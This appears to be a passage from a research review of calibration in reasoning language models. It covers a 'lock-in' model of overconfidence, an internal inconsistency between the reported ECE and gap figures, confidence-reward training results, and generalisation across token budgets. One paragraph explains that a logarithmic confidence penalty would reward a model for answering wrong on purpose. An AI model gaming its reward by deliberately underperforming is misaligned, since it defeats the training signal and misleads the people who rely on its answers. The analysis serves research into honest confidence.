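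### The lock-in model

In June 2026, Hiremath and Hiremath turned the idea of early commitment into a formal model in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*. It has three stages:

1. The model draws a first guess, h₀, from the answers it considers likely.
2. It writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on the question, h₀ and the reasoning so far.
3. It gives an answer and a confidence level based on everything it has written.

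The central assumption is that each new token is at least as likely to support the model's first guess, h₀, as the one before. Confidence rises with the share of tokens that support h₀, so longer reasoning makes the model more confident. But the answer is right only if h₀ was right, so accuracy stays the same. If h₀ is right 60% of the time and average confidence rises from 60% to 90%, overconfidence grows from zero to 30 percentage points.

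This result depends on the model never revising its first guess. If further thinking also corrects half of the wrong guesses and changes none of the right ones, accuracy rises to 80% and the gap is 10 points. The gap can shrink if confidence rises less or the model corrects more errors. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models revise their guesses, and they expect reasoning to improve calibration at first by correcting simple errors. The strict version of their model doesn't allow these corrections.

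Zhao's results show that growing certainty is often justified. At each step, Zhao sampled several answers to see how much they varied. When the answers never became noticeably more varied from one step to the next, the final answer was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for other solutions. Nearly a third of these solutions were still wrong, perhaps in some cases because the model made an early mistake and stuck with it.

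### The test of the lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small non-reasoning model, on 47 questions designed to elicit common mistakes. They asked each question three times at each of four reasoning budgets, but set the budgets only through the wording of the prompt. The prompt for the lowest budget asked for a direct answer, and the prompt for the highest asked the model to explore several approaches and check its work. Average confidence in the table is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

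| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 1.5 points |

The theory predicts that calibration error eventually rises with more reasoning, but the reported ECE was lowest at the largest budget. The gap was also smallest at that budget, where it was half as large as without reasoning.

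The ECE and the gap also can't both be right if they describe the same answers. If group b contains a share w_b of the answers, then

ECE = Σ w_b |confidence_b − accuracy_b| ≥ |Σ w_b (confidence_b − accuracy_b)| = |gap|.

A gap of 24.5 points is therefore incompatible with an ECE of 1.5. Every row of the table has this inconsistency, as does the only result for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which has a gap of 15.5 points and an ECE of 3.5.

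If the gaps are correct, reasoning seems to have made the model less overconfident in this test. Heavy reasoning raised confidence by 3 points and accuracy by 28. But the model was already 95% confident without reasoning, so its confidence could rise by at most 5 points. Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence rating. If the model tended to leave out the rating when its confidence was low, the remaining answers would make it look more confident than it was.

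Hiremath and Hiremath cite repeated errors as evidence of lock-in. The model gave the same wrong answer to a logic question with no reasoning and with light reasoning, both times with 100% confidence. But these were separate runs, so committing to an answer in one could not have influenced the other. The model may instead be prone to that error with or without light reasoning.

Their proposed remedy has a related weakness. It stops the reasoning when the model's confidence exceeds the agreement among several continuations by a set margin. If the model has settled on a wrong answer, the continuations may all repeat it because they start from the same reasoning. The gap would then be too small to trigger the rule in the cases it is meant to catch.

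To test lock-in directly, an experimenter could start the model's reasoning with a randomly chosen right or wrong answer, then let it think for different lengths. If lock-in occurs, the model should tend to keep the planted answer and become more confident in it, even when it is wrong. Bulut used a control that would help here, comparing attempts that continue from existing reasoning with fresh attempts that get the same total number of tokens.

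### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

A model's calibration may depend more on how it learned to reason than on how long it thinks. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with two kinds of reward. One gave the model a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so it had no incentive to report its confidence honestly. The other also subtracted a squared penalty for inaccurate confidence. Xuan and colleagues later modified this second reward for search agents.

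| Training tasks and reward | Accuracy on similar tasks | ECE on similar tasks | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about texts, before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correct answers and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 39 points | 47.8% | 45 points |
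| Correct answers only | 72.9% | 26 points | 52.5% | 49 points |
| Correct answers and confidence | 72.7% | 10 points | 50.9% | 25 points |

Rewarding only correct answers lowered calibration error on tasks like those used in training but raised it on others. After this training on the text questions, the model seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer, since its expected calibration error of 37 points equals its error rate. Its confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its calibration on similar tasks therefore improved only because it got more answers right.

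The confidence reward greatly reduced the error on both kinds of task, although ECE on other tasks was still high, at more than 20 points. Damani and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from extra reasoning about uncertainty, and found that both helped but the reward made a much bigger difference. When the model trained only for correctness had to analyse its uncertainty, its responses more than doubled in length, but its ECE on the text questions fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the confidence reward had an ECE of 9 points without this analysis and 3 with it.

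The choice of penalty matters because some penalties encourage deliberate mistakes. With the squared penalty, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports it accurately scores 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores zero. With a logarithmic penalty, the same 30% answer would score about −0.31 on average, so the model would do better by answering wrong on purpose.

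Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, found almost the opposite pattern after training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model only for correct answers. Its average ECE rose from 10.1 to 13.0 points on mathematics, which it was trained on, but fell on programming, logic and science questions. The increase in mathematics error came from underconfidence, since the part caused by overconfidence barely changed (6.6 points before training and 6.5 after).

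The two studies may conflict because they measured confidence differently. Damani and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number, while Wang, Zuo and colleagues used a probe to estimate confidence from activations. A model can stop expressing doubt while its activations still contain information about its likely errors.

### Confidence bunched at high values

A confidence reward can only reinforce the ratings a model actually gives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, although many of the answers were wrong. In a simplified version of the training, the adjustment to the model's tendency to state confidence level i is proportional to

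πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states that level, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the model's average reward. If the model almost never says 30%, πᵢ is close to zero, and training barely reinforces that rating even where it would earn the highest reward.

Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the confidence reward that Damani and colleagues used, and the resulting model had this problem. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

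They therefore added a stage before the reward training to teach the model to use a wider range of ratings. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target rating halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's outcome. For example, if the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. They also selected equal numbers of examples for each target.

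The extra stage reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) after the reward training from 14.5 to 8.6 points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other tasks. Accuracy rose by nearly 2 points on both.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) avoids the sampling problem by representing the model's confidence as the relative probability of two reserved tokens. Training can adjust this probability directly, even if the model has never output a particular confidence value.

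### Confidence at budgets not used in training

Evidence that confidence training carries over to other thinking budgets is limited. Wang, Luo and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens during training, then tested the models on the 2026 AIME at several limits. At a 10,000-token limit, expected calibration error (ECE) was 22.7 points after reward training alone and 11.0 points with the extra stage. The extra stage also lowered ECE at every other limit they tested.

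A higher limit doesn't necessarily make a model think longer. The models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with a limit kept their reasoning short even when they were allowed to write far more. If the same happens after confidence training, a test with a higher limit would mostly measure confidence after the usual amount of thinking, and good results would be weak evidence that confidence is accurate after much longer reasoning.

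The cap on reasoning length used in training can also change what the model learns, so better calibration at a short budget may come with worse answers. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) combined confidence rewards with a penalty for long reasoning. When the penalty began at 512 tokens, the rewards improved calibration but lowered accuracy on one test of decision-making.

Another approach is to train confidence at several points in the reasoning. Wang, Zuo and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off at various lengths and sampled answers at each cut to estimate its chance of being right. The reward was higher when the probe gave more confidence to cuts where most answers were right than to cuts where most were wrong. On mathematics, average ECE was 9.1 points, compared with 13.0 after training only for correct answers, and accuracy was almost the same. However, the reward depends only on the difference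 in confidence between the two groups of cuts, so it doesn't require a rating of 70% to mean a 70% chance of being right.

*CALIBER* trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On every set of questions, the change in confidence was substantially more positive for right answers than for wrong ones. This suggests that training can make models adjust their confidence based on what they work out, instead of becoming more confident the longer they reason.

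An experimenter could test whether this carries over to other budgets by training copies of one model with the same confidence reward but different token caps, then having each copy answer at every budget. The experimenter would need to record how many tokens each copy actually used and measure its confidence the same way each time. If each copy stayed well calibrated only near its training cap, it would have learned how often it succeeds at that budget rather than how to judge its answers at any budget.
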